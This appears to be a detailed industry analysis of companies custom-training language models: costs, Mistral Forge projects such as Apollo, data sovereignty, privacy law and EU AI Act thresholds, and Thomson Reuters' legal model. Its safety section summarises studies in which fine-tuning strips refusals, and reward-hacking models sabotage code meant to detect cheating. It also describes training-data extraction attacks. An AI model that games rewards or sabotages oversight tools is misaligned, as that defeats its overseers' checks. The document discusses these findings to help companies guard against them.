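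Suppose the bank wants a dense model with 7 billion parameters. Training it from scratch takes 140 billion tokens, 133 billion of them general text. If the bank starts from an existing checkpoint, it can train on its own 7 billion tokens plus the same amount of replay data. Under the earlier assumptions about speed and price, training from scratch costs about $12,000 and training from the checkpoint costs about $1,200.

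The $11,000 saving is hardly decisive. Quality matters more, because the $12,000 model would have been trained on less than a hundredth as much general text as Llama. Matching Llama's 15 trillion tokens would cost about $1.3 million, and the bank would still have to find and clean the text.

Starting from a checkpoint saves computation when the replay data is smaller than the general text a new model would need. Bloomberg's case was unusual because its financial collection plus an equal amount of replay data would have come to 727 billion tokens, more than the 569 billion it used. A checkpoint would have saved no computation, though a strong one would have given Bloomberg a better model. Few strong checkpoints were available at the time, and Meta released the first LLaMA while Wu and colleagues were writing their paper. Bloomberg's decision to train from scratch was therefore much more reasonable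 then than it would be now.

AI Singapore built the first version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch. For later versions, *SEA-LION* (2025) instead describes continued pretraining from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2.

### Reasons to start from zero anyway

AI Singapore originally chose to train from scratch because it wanted to use only text without copyright restrictions, and Meta hadn't disclosed Llama 2's training data, Computer Weekly reports. Further training can't remove that uncertainty from an existing model. But training from scratch only helps if a company chooses its text carefully. BloombergGPT's general training data included 21 billion tokens from Books3, a collection of books copied from a pirate library.

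A new model can also have its own tokeniser, the component that divides text into tokens. Bloomberg didn't train its tokeniser on financial documents, but it treats some common phrases as single tokens, and the other models' tokenisers needed 10% to 12% more tokens for the same financial text. That difference makes training and using the model a little cheaper, but it wouldn't justify building a new one. The benefit can be far greater for a language like Tamil, where a tokeniser designed for English may break one word into many pieces. Engineers can add tokens to an existing model, but the model then has to learn them from the new data.

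Architecture matters when no available model fits the hardware, as may happen with DSO's autonomous systems. Training from scratch is also most affordable for small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters needs 60 billion tokens and about 750 processor-hours, which would cost about $2,250. A good reasoning model would need far more training, and distilling a larger model might work better. DSO hasn't said which method it will use.

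The strongest reason for a defence laboratory to train a model from scratch is independence. If DSO can choose the data, design the model and complete the training, it can keep making new models after a foreign supplier withdraws. DSO needed Mistral's help to learn how to do this with an MoE model, so it won't have shown that it is independent until it trains the next one alone.

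## Ericsson, C3 AI and others: languages that public data lacks

General models were able to catch up with BloombergGPT because most of its financial text came from websites that other developers could also read. But they can't use public text to learn a language that exists only inside one company. Salamanca told VentureBeat that existing models couldn't handle material such as an internal language at Ericsson, a hedge fund's private language for quantitative work, and a public institution's damaged manuscripts.

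### Why a manual may not be enough

RAG works best when the answer is in one or two passages. Code is harder, because even a short program uses many features of a language. Suppose the bank writes its lending checks in its own language, and an employee asks for a program that lists last month's exceptions without an officer's signature. The employee doesn't mention how the language compares dates, reads a table or ends a loop, but the program needs all of these. If it needs 15 features and the search finds the right page for each one 90% of the time, it finds all 15 about 21% of the time.

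The bank could skip the search and put the whole manual in the prompt. A 200-page manual is perhaps 130,000 tokens, which Small 4 can process at once for about two cents at its launch price. But manuals mostly explain rules. Programmers also learn from existing code, which shows which of two similar functions everybody uses and which combinations cause trouble. A model trained on little code in a language tends to follow the conventions of better-known ones, and small errors add up. A 40-line program works 45% of the time if each line has a 98% chance of being right, and 92% of the time if that chance is 99.8%.

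Training on thousands of real programs is the obvious way to get that kind of fluency, if the company has them. But two million lines of code, at ten tokens a line, is only 20 million tokens, and continued pretraining commonly needs hundreds of millions. The company would probably have to add synthetic programs and filter out the invalid ones with its own compiler, the software that prepares code to run.

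### Ericsson and the hedge fund

Salamanca said Mistral customised Codestral, its coding model, to translate Ericsson's old code from the internal language into a modern one. She said this turned a year-long manual migration, for which each engineer needs six months of onboarding, into "something that's really more scalable and faster". This statement by the vendor is the only evidence for the effect, and she didn't say how much code Mistral trained on, which training method it used or how many of the translations worked.

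Ericsson has confirmed the goal of translating legacy code but has not confirmed any results. Its February 2026 announcement of the partnership lists this as one target, alongside 6G research and agents for complex workflows. In May, two months after Salamanca spoke of a "concrete impact", Mistral's *Ericsson applies advanced, customized AI to make networks smarter and more efficient* (2026) still listed code translation under "initial work". Salamanca may have been describing a pilot or what the partners hoped to achieve.

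Translating out of an unseen language is also easier than writing in one, since the model only has to read the unfamiliar code. If the old program still runs, engineers can give both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. Mistral made this comparison when it moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, a language from the 1970s, to C++ for a European energy operator. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026), Mistral's account of the project, mentions no custom training. When agents worked alone, they produced functional C++ that looked like Fortran. The team got better code when reservoir engineers reviewed the design of each module and people checked the agents' changes.

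In the same article, Mistral calls translating syntax "a largely solved task" for languages that aren't completely obscure. Ericsson's language may well be obscure enough to need training, whereas public code contains plenty of Fortran. Even with that training, Ericsson would still have to design the new program and prove that it behaves like the old one.

Ericsson has published figures for a different coding task, turning test steps written in English into Java. In *Test code generation at Ericsson using Program Analysis Augmented Fine Tuned LLMs*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that with simple prompting the model called functions that Ericsson's code didn't contain. They combined retrieval and training by adding the relevant classes, their methods and two retrieved examples to each prompt, then fine-tuning an 8x7B mixture-of-experts model on prompts in this format. Its score,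 which measures whether the code uses the same methods as a developer's version, rose by an average of 8%, about level with a much larger 8x22B model. Java is a public language and only the functions were private, so this is a milder problem than a language that public data lacks.

Even less is known about the hedge fund, which Salamanca didn't name. She said firms like this one keep their quantitative languages on their own premises. Mistral trained the model by reinforcement learning against the fund's own benchmarks. Salamanca said it gave the fund "the competitive edge that was needed", but she didn't describe the fund's data or give a score. Again, this claim comes only from the vendor. A higher score on a coding benchmark also wouldn't show that the fund made more money.

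### Damaged manuscripts: the Apollo project

Salamanca didn't name the public institution either, but it is almost certainly the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The Academy began a project with Mistral and Reply in October 2025, according to its *Decoding Antiquity*, and the project's first product is Apollo, a model that fills gaps in Ancient Greek texts. *Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in detail and confirms that it was trained with Forge.

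Historians have far more material than they can read. Anna Dolganov, the project's leader, says in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AI cracks the code of papyrus* (2026) that more than a million Greek papyri survive and that scholars have catalogued barely 6% of them. Many of the papyri are full of holes.

The method is called fill-in-the-middle. For the invented English line "received from the far[gap] of wheat", the software gives the model the text after the gap, then the text before it, and the model continues with something like "mer ten sacks". This is ordinary next-token prediction on rearranged text, except that training counts only errors in the missing part. The model also learns where to stop. Earlier systems required the exact number of missing letters, which is often impossible to determine on papyrus because handwriting varies in width and whole edges may have broken off.

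The data consisted of about 600 million words of Greek from antiquity to 1900, plus transcriptions of papyri and stone inscriptions. The team hid random stretches of 1 to 25 characters for the model to restore. Training started from a 24-billion-parameter base checkpoint of Mistral Small and ran for 10,000 steps of 65,536 tokens each, or 655 million tokens in total.

The final run used a single server with eight H100 processors. It would take about eight hours and cost $200 by the six-operations rule, at the speed and price assumed for the bank. The full project cost far more. Dolganov has raised $810,000 from the American funder Schmidt Sciences for a Latin model, as News.at's *KI lernt nach Altgriechisch auch Latein* (2026) reports.

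Some of the money in such projects goes on finding out what doesn't work. The team first tried continued pretraining on modern Greek for 90,000 steps on 16 processors. That model restored only 13.6% of test gaps in everyday papyri, such as receipts and letters, while an early version without that stage restored 29.2%. Papyri made up 2.1% of the early version's training tokens. Tripling their share, spreading gap lengths evenly and adding optional hints about length raised the score to 45.6%. This supports Salamanca's argument that a tested training recipe is valuable. But Mistral's researchers had to find this recipe by trial and error, so a customer with unusual data shouldn't expect Forge to come with the right one.

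The team also compared Apollo with general models on 200 gaps in everyday papyri. The table shows how often each model's first answer was correct, with every gap length from 1 to 20 characters counting equally.

| Model | With the exact gap length | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Restore | 44.7% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Cullhed's papyrus model | 14.7% | Cannot run |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.3% | 9.1% |

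Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but a threefold lead is hard to close. Eric Cullhed's earlier 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for papyri, did no better than Claude, which suggests that specialised training may not help if the training method is poor.

Twenty specialists then judged restorations without knowing who or what had produced them. On everyday papyri they preferred Apollo's suggestions to those of Cullhed's model in 59% of cases and preferred Cullhed's in 14%, with ties in the rest. McGovern and colleagues also report that Apollo was at least as good as the published human restoration 77% of the time. The specialists didn't judge all of those cases. Apollo's first answer matched the editor's in 63% of gaps, which the team counted as ties. In the other 37%, specialists rated Apollo equal or better 36.7% of the time:

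0.63 + 0.37 × 0.367 ≈ 0.77

When Apollo and the editor disagreed, the specialists preferred the editor's version 55% of the time.

Mistral (2026) advertises Apollo with the phrase "Hours, not years". In the timed test, specialists without it needed a median of three minutes per excerpt. Apollo saved them an average of 1.3 minutes, and they were faster with it on 11 of 20 texts. It seems more useful for catching things people miss than for saving time. One tax receipt was missing the name of its issuer, Germanos, who had also signed it. Both specialists using Apollo restored the name, but only one of the four without it did.

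Apollo is good evidence that a custom-trained model can beat general models on a specialised task, but it does little to show that the gain comes from data those models have never seen. Most of its training text came from public-domain or open-access collections, so general models have probably been trained on much of it, although Salamanca said they failed because "they've never seen the data". Apollo's advantage more likely comes from concentrated training on Greek and on this exact task. Salamanca said in March that the institution's researchers were already using the model. The Academy did not announce that the first stage was complete until September, in APA-OTS's *AVISO* (2026), so the researchers were presumably using a prototype in March.

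### C3 AI's Narwhal

C3 AI, an American maker of business software, isn't a Forge customer, but it provides a closer test of the argument. Developers on its platform write code for its proprietary Type System, which doesn't appear in public training data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models with retrieval alone passed 11% of C3 AI's internal coding test. Frontier models with agents and tools passed around 60%, but took roughly two minutes to respond. C3 AI instead fine-tunes open models to produce Narwhal, which handles coding for the platform, documentation, customer support and tools for agents.

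The 11% fits the idea that looking up pages is a poor way to write an unfamiliar language. Lorica argues that the models could look up the facts they needed but didn't understand the system behind them. That may be right, but agents and tools added about 49 points without changing the weights. An agent can look up one feature, try it, read the error message and look up the next, so it doesn't depend on a single search finding everything.

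At two minutes per request, a developer who makes 30 requests a day would spend an hour waiting. A two-minute delay is too long for code suggestions that appear during typing, but it hardly matters for a job that runs overnight. Both percentages are for the alternatives to Narwhal, so they show that C3 AI had a problem but not how well training solved it. A fair comparison needs Narwhal's pass rate and response time on the same tasks, including tasks that don't closely resemble any in its training data.

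C3 AI has repeated the process over five generations as better open models appeared. It must do so because each new base model hasn't been trained on the Type System. Reusing its own code, documentation, production feedback and tests makes each repetition cheaper. A customer that buys one Forge project without building such a collection would be in a much weaker position when the next base model comes out.

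### How far agents get without training

The main objection to training a model on an unfamiliar language is that recent models can learn one while they work. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tests this on Cangjie, a young programming language from Huawei. The paper's agent explores the documentation, writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes. It clearly outperformed both fine-tuning and RAG. This result contradicts the claim that a model must have an unfamiliar language in its weights, although it covers only one language.

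Models also start with more ability in such languages than one might expect. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines FORM, a language that physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks, including GLM-5.2, which has 756 billion parameters. The newer GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of a different set of 32 problems, also without documentation. Those problems were self-contained and closer to general symbolic programming, while the 100 tasks depended on FORM's own idioms. A company that wants to find out whether a model can already use its language should therefore test the model on typical work, because a few simple exercises could be misleading in either direction.

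FORM and Cangjie are public, however, so models may have seen some code in them. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) has the same problem with two other new languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Its researchers couldn't verify that the models had never trained on either, because developers don't describe their training data in enough detail. Results on public languages could therefore overstate how well general models would do on Ericsson's.

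*AgentScript-Eval* (2026) introduces a benchmark for AgentScript, a language Salesforce customers use to build conversational agents. It covers five models in seven set-ups, from a single attempt to agents with packs of instructions about the language. The researchers knew of no earlier public benchmark for a company-specific language in active use, so until recently outsiders had little to compare with claims like Salamanca's.

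One production study suggests that the main benefit of training may be speed. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) covers a workflow service whose millions of users describe a task in English and get a program in the service's own language. The team compared small fine-tuned models with its existing system, GPT-4 with RAG. The small models produced code of comparable quality, much faster and at much lower cost. GPT-4 is an old model, so a current one would probably write better code, but a small model should still be faster. For a service this busy, that speed could justify training even if an agent can eventually write the same program.

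The case for training is different when a language lacks good documentation. The Cangjie agent relied on well-structured documentation and a working system to run its code. An old internal language may have neither, and its existing programs may be the only source to learn it from. An agent can read those programs too, but it has to work out the language again in each session unless someone saves its notes, whereas a trained model keeps what it has learned.

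## Who controls the data, the weights and the model's behaviour

The internal languages of Ericsson and the hedge fund are worth training on because outsiders have never seen them. These companies therefore need to protect their training data above all, and its safety depends largely on whose computers run the training.

### Where Forge can train and run a model

Customers can train on Mistral's own clusters, on Mistral Compute or in their own data centres, according to VentureBeat. Mistral AI also offers private clouds for running the finished model. Mistral AI's *Cloudera and Mistral Partner for Sovereign Enterprise AI*, a September 2026 announcement with the data-software company Cloudera, adds public clouds and air-gapped machines to the options.

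| Location | Who could see the data | Who has the weights | Whose law applies to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own clusters | Mistral's administrators and any researchers running the job | Mistral, until it hands over the model and deletes its copy | France and the EU, plus the country where the machines are |
| Mistral Compute | Mistral's administrators | The customer, on machines Mistral runs | The same |
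| Another company's private cloud | That company's administrators | The customer, on the provider's machines | The provider's home country, plus the country where the machines are |
| The customer's own machines | The customer and anyone it lets in | The customer | The customer's own country |

The table shows what each arrangement makes possible, but a contract can set stricter limits. Mistral AI promises "strict data isolation" on the Forge page but doesn't explain how it works. Some recent Nvidia processors can keep data encrypted in memory during computation, which makes the data much harder for an administrator to read. A customer that rents machines should ask whether Mistral uses this feature and who holds the encryption keys.

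Mistral Compute took on its first external customers in March 2026, according to Mistral AI. Banks lent $830 million for 13,800 Nvidia processors at a site near Paris. The site will be used to train customers' models as well as Mistral's own, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks.

Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Customers who use Mistral's servers can now choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the US. Mistral still allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the chosen region, so a customer that can't accept any transfer needs to check the list of subcontractors. Mistral announced this choice of region for inference, not for Forge training.

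### Which governments can demand the data

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever it is stored, as Xpert.Digital explains. With a valid warrant, US authorities can therefore obtain data that an American cloud company stores in Frankfurt.

Mistral is French, which reduces this risk but may not remove it. The Act can apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the US, and Mistral processes requests there. French courts can also demand data. Customers are safest when they own the machines or keep the encryption keys, because the operator then has nothing readable to hand over.

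Mistral's deal with Microsoft shows how confusing control over data can get. The deal was announced in July 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft to build out Azure infrastructure* reports that customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud will be able to use Mistral's data centres in France. A bank that rented capacity this way would have its data in a French company's building, but US law could still apply if Microsoft controlled the data. According to *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties*, an analyst's note (Patience, 2026), Microsoft presents the arrangement as one option among several, not as the default choice for sovereignty. The deal also lets customers run Mistral models on fully disconnected Azure machines, so Microsoft cannot access the data remotely.

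### Mistral's staff on the customer's premises

Salamanca told VentureBeat that when customers train on their own clusters, "we don't see anything of it". It is plausible that Mistral's servers receive none of the data, because training on a customer's machines doesn't require sending any text to Mistral. The customer can test this by blocking all outgoing connections and checking that Forge still works. Error reports are especially worth checking, because they sometimes include part of the text that caused the error.

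The claim is much less convincing when applied to Mistral's staff. An embedded scientist who wants to know why the bank's model gets loan exceptions wrong will usually have to read some loan files. HTX hasn't said what data the Mistral members of the Phoenix team could open.

A careful customer can give the scientist an account on the customer's computers, log which files the scientist opens, and replace real names with invented ones. It can also have its own staff read the most sensitive files and describe the errors. The scientist will still learn some things about the customer. One who has trained a hedge fund's model knows what the fund tests for and may work for a rival next year, so the contract should cover that risk. Salamanca's statement would be accurate if reworded to say that Mistral receives no data except what the customer shows to Mistral's staff.

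### What owning the weights does not settle

Mistral AI tells Cloudera's customers that they will keep ownership of their data and the resulting models. Those models still contain Mistral's work, so the licence on the base model matters. Small 4's permissive licence causes few problems, but Mistral hasn't released the weights of Mistral Medium 3.1, the base for HTX's Phoenix model, so HTX's rights depend on its contract. A company in that position needs to know whether it can share the model with a subsidiary, hire another firm to retrain it, and keep using it if Mistral goes bankrupt or the contract ends.

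The weights can also reveal training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to output more than 10,000 training passages word for word, partly by asking it to repeat a single word forever. The queries cost about $200. OpenAI could block that method on its own servers, but someone who steals a bank's weights can keep trying different methods without being blocked.

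Repetition makes the problem much worse. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022), found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicate files therefore helps, but a borrower's name and address may still appear in an application, a contract and twelve different letters, so the bank should replace such details before training. It can also plant invented customers in the data, some once and some ten times. If the finished model can complete their account numbers, real customers are at risk too.

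Access rights are even harder to preserve. A retrieval system can limit each employee to the files they have permission to see, but a model can't apply those permissions because training mixes every file into the same weights. If the bank trains a model on its private clients' files, a clerk in any branch may be able to get information about those clients by asking the right question. Instructing the model not to reveal it will stop some attempts but not all.

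The bank could train a separate LoRA file for each confidentiality group and load only the ones an employee may use. That works for three departments with clear boundaries. With ten groups that employees can belong to in any combination, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of permissions, and separately trained LoRA files may not work well together. It is simpler to train only on material that every user of the model may see and leave the rest in a retrieval index.

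Deletion raises a similar problem. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can sometimes require a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. Deleting the data from a retrieval index takes minutes. But the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If people can extract personal data from the weights, deleting the original file may not be enough.

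The reliable solution is to train again without the file. At the earlier estimate of $1,000 for continued pretraining of Small 4, the bank could do this every month for $12,000 a year in computing, plus post-training and tests. A full Phoenix-sized run would cost at least $830,000 each time. But if personal data appeared only in the last two of Phoenix's five stages, the team could repeat just those stages from the preceding checkpoint for about $42,000. Customers should therefore add personal data as late as possible, if they need it at all.

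Researchers have also developed "unlearning" methods, which try to remove information from a model with a little extra training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. After unlearning designed to preserve their usefulness, models retained 21% of the targeted information on average. The figure rose to 83% after the team quantised the models, compressing their weights to four bits. A bank that relied on unlearning would therefore have to repeat its privacy tests after quantisation.

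### Defence, banking and health

In defence, a model trained on secret documents is itself secret. If a laboratory trains a model on both secret and restricted files, everyone who uses it needs clearance for the secret ones. Mistral's scientists also need that clearance if they see the data. Mistral AI's *Sovereign AI for public institutions* lists DSO and Singapore's defence ministry as customers and offers to run models "at the edge", meaning on devices in the field. An enemy that captures a drone may also capture the weights, even if the training cluster was air-gapped. A model for a drone should therefore be trained only on what the drone needs for its task.

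EU banks must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 and regulates their reliance on technology suppliers. A contract for a technology service must state where the supplier will process data and how the bank will get it back if the supplier fails. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs the right to inspect the supplier and a tested plan for leaving it.

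If the bank used Mistral Compute for its lending model, it would probably need the right to audit Mistral's data centres. A copy of the weights would make leaving Mistral much easier, because the bank could quickly run the model elsewhere. However, the bank would also have to show that it can retrain the model without Forge when lending rules change, so it would need to keep its training data and settings in formats other tools can read. Running Forge on the bank's own machines would avoid the data-centre audit, but Mistral may still count as a supplier if it provides updates and support.

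Health data gets special protection under the GDPR, and some countries add their own rules. In France, an outside company that hosts identifiable patient records needs a certificate. A hospital training on such records at Mistral Compute should check that Mistral's certificate covers the exact service it will use. A hospital that uses its own machines avoids this requirement but still needs a legal basis for training.

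Under the European Health Data Space, most of whose rules on research access apply from March 2029, researchers will be able to train models on health records inside a secure computing environment, but they may download only non-personal data from it. A model that has memorised a patient's record and can reproduce it would not qualify. A hospital group that hopes to keep the weights should therefore plan, before training starts, how to test whether records can be extracted from the model. Otherwise it might pay for a model that it can't take out.

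### When retraining makes a company the model's provider

The EU's AI Act has duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rule of thumb: such a model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model like BloombergGPT would now exceed that figure, with 1.7 × 10^23 operations. (The Commission doesn't count calculations that engineers repeat to save memory.)

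A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold depends on the type of model:

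- For a model with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

If an EU bank repeats the Phoenix recipe, which took roughly 9.5 × 10^23 operations, on a dense model with 123 billion parameters, the answer depends on the base model and on what the bank knows about it.

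| What the bank knows about the base model | Threshold | Does the bank exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer used 3 trillion tokens | 7.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Its developer used 10 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Training compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Training compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes, by a factor of 29 |

With a base model of this size, the bank would stay below the threshold if it knew the model's training compute and the model was trained on more than 3.9 trillion tokens, three times what Phoenix's training used. Many recent models were trained on far more, so the bank would probably stay below. If it didn't know the compute, the same run could put it far above the threshold, so it should ask Mistral for the figure before it starts. The bank's much smaller run on Small 4, at 5 × 10^20 operations, would be 1/66 of even the lowest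 threshold in the table.

A model the bank uses only internally could still count as being on the market. The Commission takes this view if a company uses the model in processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Lending decisions could meet either condition.

The embedded scientists make it harder to tell who the model's provider is. When a company has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market, that company is the provider. But the Commission counts further work by the original developer, or on its behalf, as part of the original model's lifecycle. If Mistral's staff retrain Mistral's model for a bank, both descriptions might seem to fit. Control over the weights may be an important factor, which would point to the bank if it holds them. The contract should specify who will do the paperwork, but it can't change who is legally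 the provider.

For most companies the duties are manageable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* limits them to the modification. The company must document what it changed and what new data it used, have a copyright policy for that data and publish a summary of it. A bank or hedge fund may mind the disclosure more than the expense. The duties are heavier for a company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

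These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes no change to the one-third rule. The law firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission published them on 18 July 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, an FAQ from the Commission's AI Office also ties a company's duties to how far it modifies a model and how much operational control it has.

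Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Retrainers close to the threshold should therefore keep a written compute estimate, for which the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error.

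The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, and these may matter more to the bank. They start on 2 December 2027 and apply whether the bank trains a custom model or uses a standard one with retrieval. They may still apply if an officer makes the final decision. Mayer Brown explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a system that gives a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role", while one that only directs the officer to relevant information may be exempt. Medical devices that contain high-risk AI have until August 2028. Systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes are outside the Act.

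### Safety after further training

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that a compute threshold misses changes that need little compute but greatly alter a model's risks. Experiments on fine-tuning support this objection.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) gave an early demonstration. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised the share of harmful test requests that got a fully harmful answer from 1.8% to 88.8%. Harmless data also did damage, which is more worrying for ordinary companies. After training on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. These models are old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to Mistral's current ones, but training that rewards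 a model for always answering can still weaken its habit of refusing.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned what kind of assistant it was supposed to be, as well as how to write insecure code.

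*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, is relevant to banks and hospitals. Its training sets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do dangerous sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent in 99% of cases, so their answers didn't look broken. The effect appeared in a model with only 500 million parameters, and a rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to produce it in a larger one.

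The researchers in these experiments deliberately chose bad data, so a bank's archive with a few poor recommendations should be much less dangerous. The bank should still remove files from a period when it mis-sold products, or label them clearly as examples of what not to do.

Reinforcement learning can cause similar trouble without any bad examples. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that a model which learned to cheat on programming tests also began to behave badly elsewhere. When asked to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had given the model documents that described ways to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often customers' models will learn to do so. The finding is particularly relevant to companies that train against their own benchmarks, as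 the hedge fund did.

Several remedies work at least partly. Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, which reduced the damage but did not remove it. OpenAI researchers, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), restored good behaviour in a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. The Anthropic team reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but no longer generalised from cheating to other bad behaviour. If the company can find the flaws in its tests, fixing them so that cheating fails is better.

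Forge customers who start from a base checkpoint have more work to do, because the model has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests reliably. Phoenix's developers wrote a behaviour policy and tested the model against it, and a smaller company will need at least a short version of both. The bank could keep 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that sound alarming, and run both sets after every training stage and again after compression. A rise in full compliance with the harmful requests from 2% to 5% would mean 25 bad answers instead of 10, which is unlikely to be chance. The harmless set would show whether fixing the problem had made the model refuse too much.

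The bank also needs someone to keep doing this after release. The developer of a hosted model can block a newly discovered attack for all its customers at once. A bank that runs its own weights has to learn about the attack, test its model and install the fix itself.

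## Thomson Reuters and Cursor: customising another developer's open model

A company can do all of this work without Forge. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax research, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, each took an open-weight model from a Chinese developer and trained it further with their own engineers. Both have published detailed technical reports, which give a good idea of the work a Forge customer would pay Mistral to help with.

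### How Thomson Reuters trained its model

Thomson Reuters launched its model, Thomson, in August 2026. The Logic reports that the company's shares plummeted in February after Anthropic, whose models it also uses, launched a legal tool. This gave Thomson Reuters a commercial reason to want its own model. It had started with commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning, which, according to Lorica, improved performance on the targeted tasks but made the models worse at other things.

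In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe a much deeper approach. The larger of the two Thomson models started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The team continued pretraining it on 200 billion tokens selected from over 19 trillion tokens of public and company text. About a third of the selected tokens came from company documents, a third from synthetic text based on those documents, and a third from replay data.

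A language model made the synthetic text by rewriting documents in more useful forms. For example, it turned a court opinion about prison transfers into a short lesson on the legal questions and the court's reasoning, followed by practice questions with answers. Such text is closer than the original opinion to what an assistant has to write, so training on it should damage the assistant's skills less.

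That damage was a serious concern because the team started from a finished assistant instead of a base checkpoint. The engineers tried to limit it with LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training. Each method protected the old skills, but the model learned correspondingly less about law. After post-training, none of these versions was better than a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

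The team got better results by training hard and then mixing the new weights with the old ones:

merged weight = (1 − m) × old weight + m × new weight

If training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.70 and m is 0.3, the merged weight is 0.56. With a suitable m, merging recovered most of the lost general ability. After post-training, the merged model beat the version without continued pretraining on both legal and general tests. Phoenix's developers averaged checkpoints from the same run to cancel noise, whereas this kind of merging deliberately undoes part of the training.

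Post-training consisted of DPO and then reinforcement learning. The team skipped a separate SFT stage because it had caused rapid forgetting. In the main reinforcement learning exercise, the model received a legal question, searched Thomson Reuters' own databases, opened documents and wrote a report with citations. Software then split the report into claims, and another language model compared each claim with its cited sources.

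| Result of the check | Score |
|---|---|
| The source supports the claim | 1 |
| The source partly supports it | 0.5 |
| The claim has no citation | 0.1 |
| The source is irrelevant | 0.05 |
| The source contradicts the claim | 0 |

A report with two supported claims, one contradicted claim and one irrelevant citation would score (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.05) / 4, or 0.51. Other rewards checked that cited cases existed and discouraged the model from citing the same case repeatedly. During the first stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller Thomson model's share of supported claims rose from 47% to 65%, and its share of uncited claims fell from 13% to about 1%. The share of claims that contradicted their source stayed about the same.

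### Why a $450,000 run cost $40 million

The final training run for the large model cost less than $450,000 in computing. It used 87,842 hours of Nvidia B200 processor time, at about $5 an hour. Reinforcement learning took 57% of that time and continued pretraining 41%.

The whole project cost about $40 million over two years, nearly 90 times as much. Chen and colleagues say the total includes staff, computing, pay for legal experts, and outside suppliers, but they don't give the amount for each. The table shows a possible breakdown; only the total and the cost of the final run come from Thomson Reuters.

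| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Reported | Under $0.45 million |
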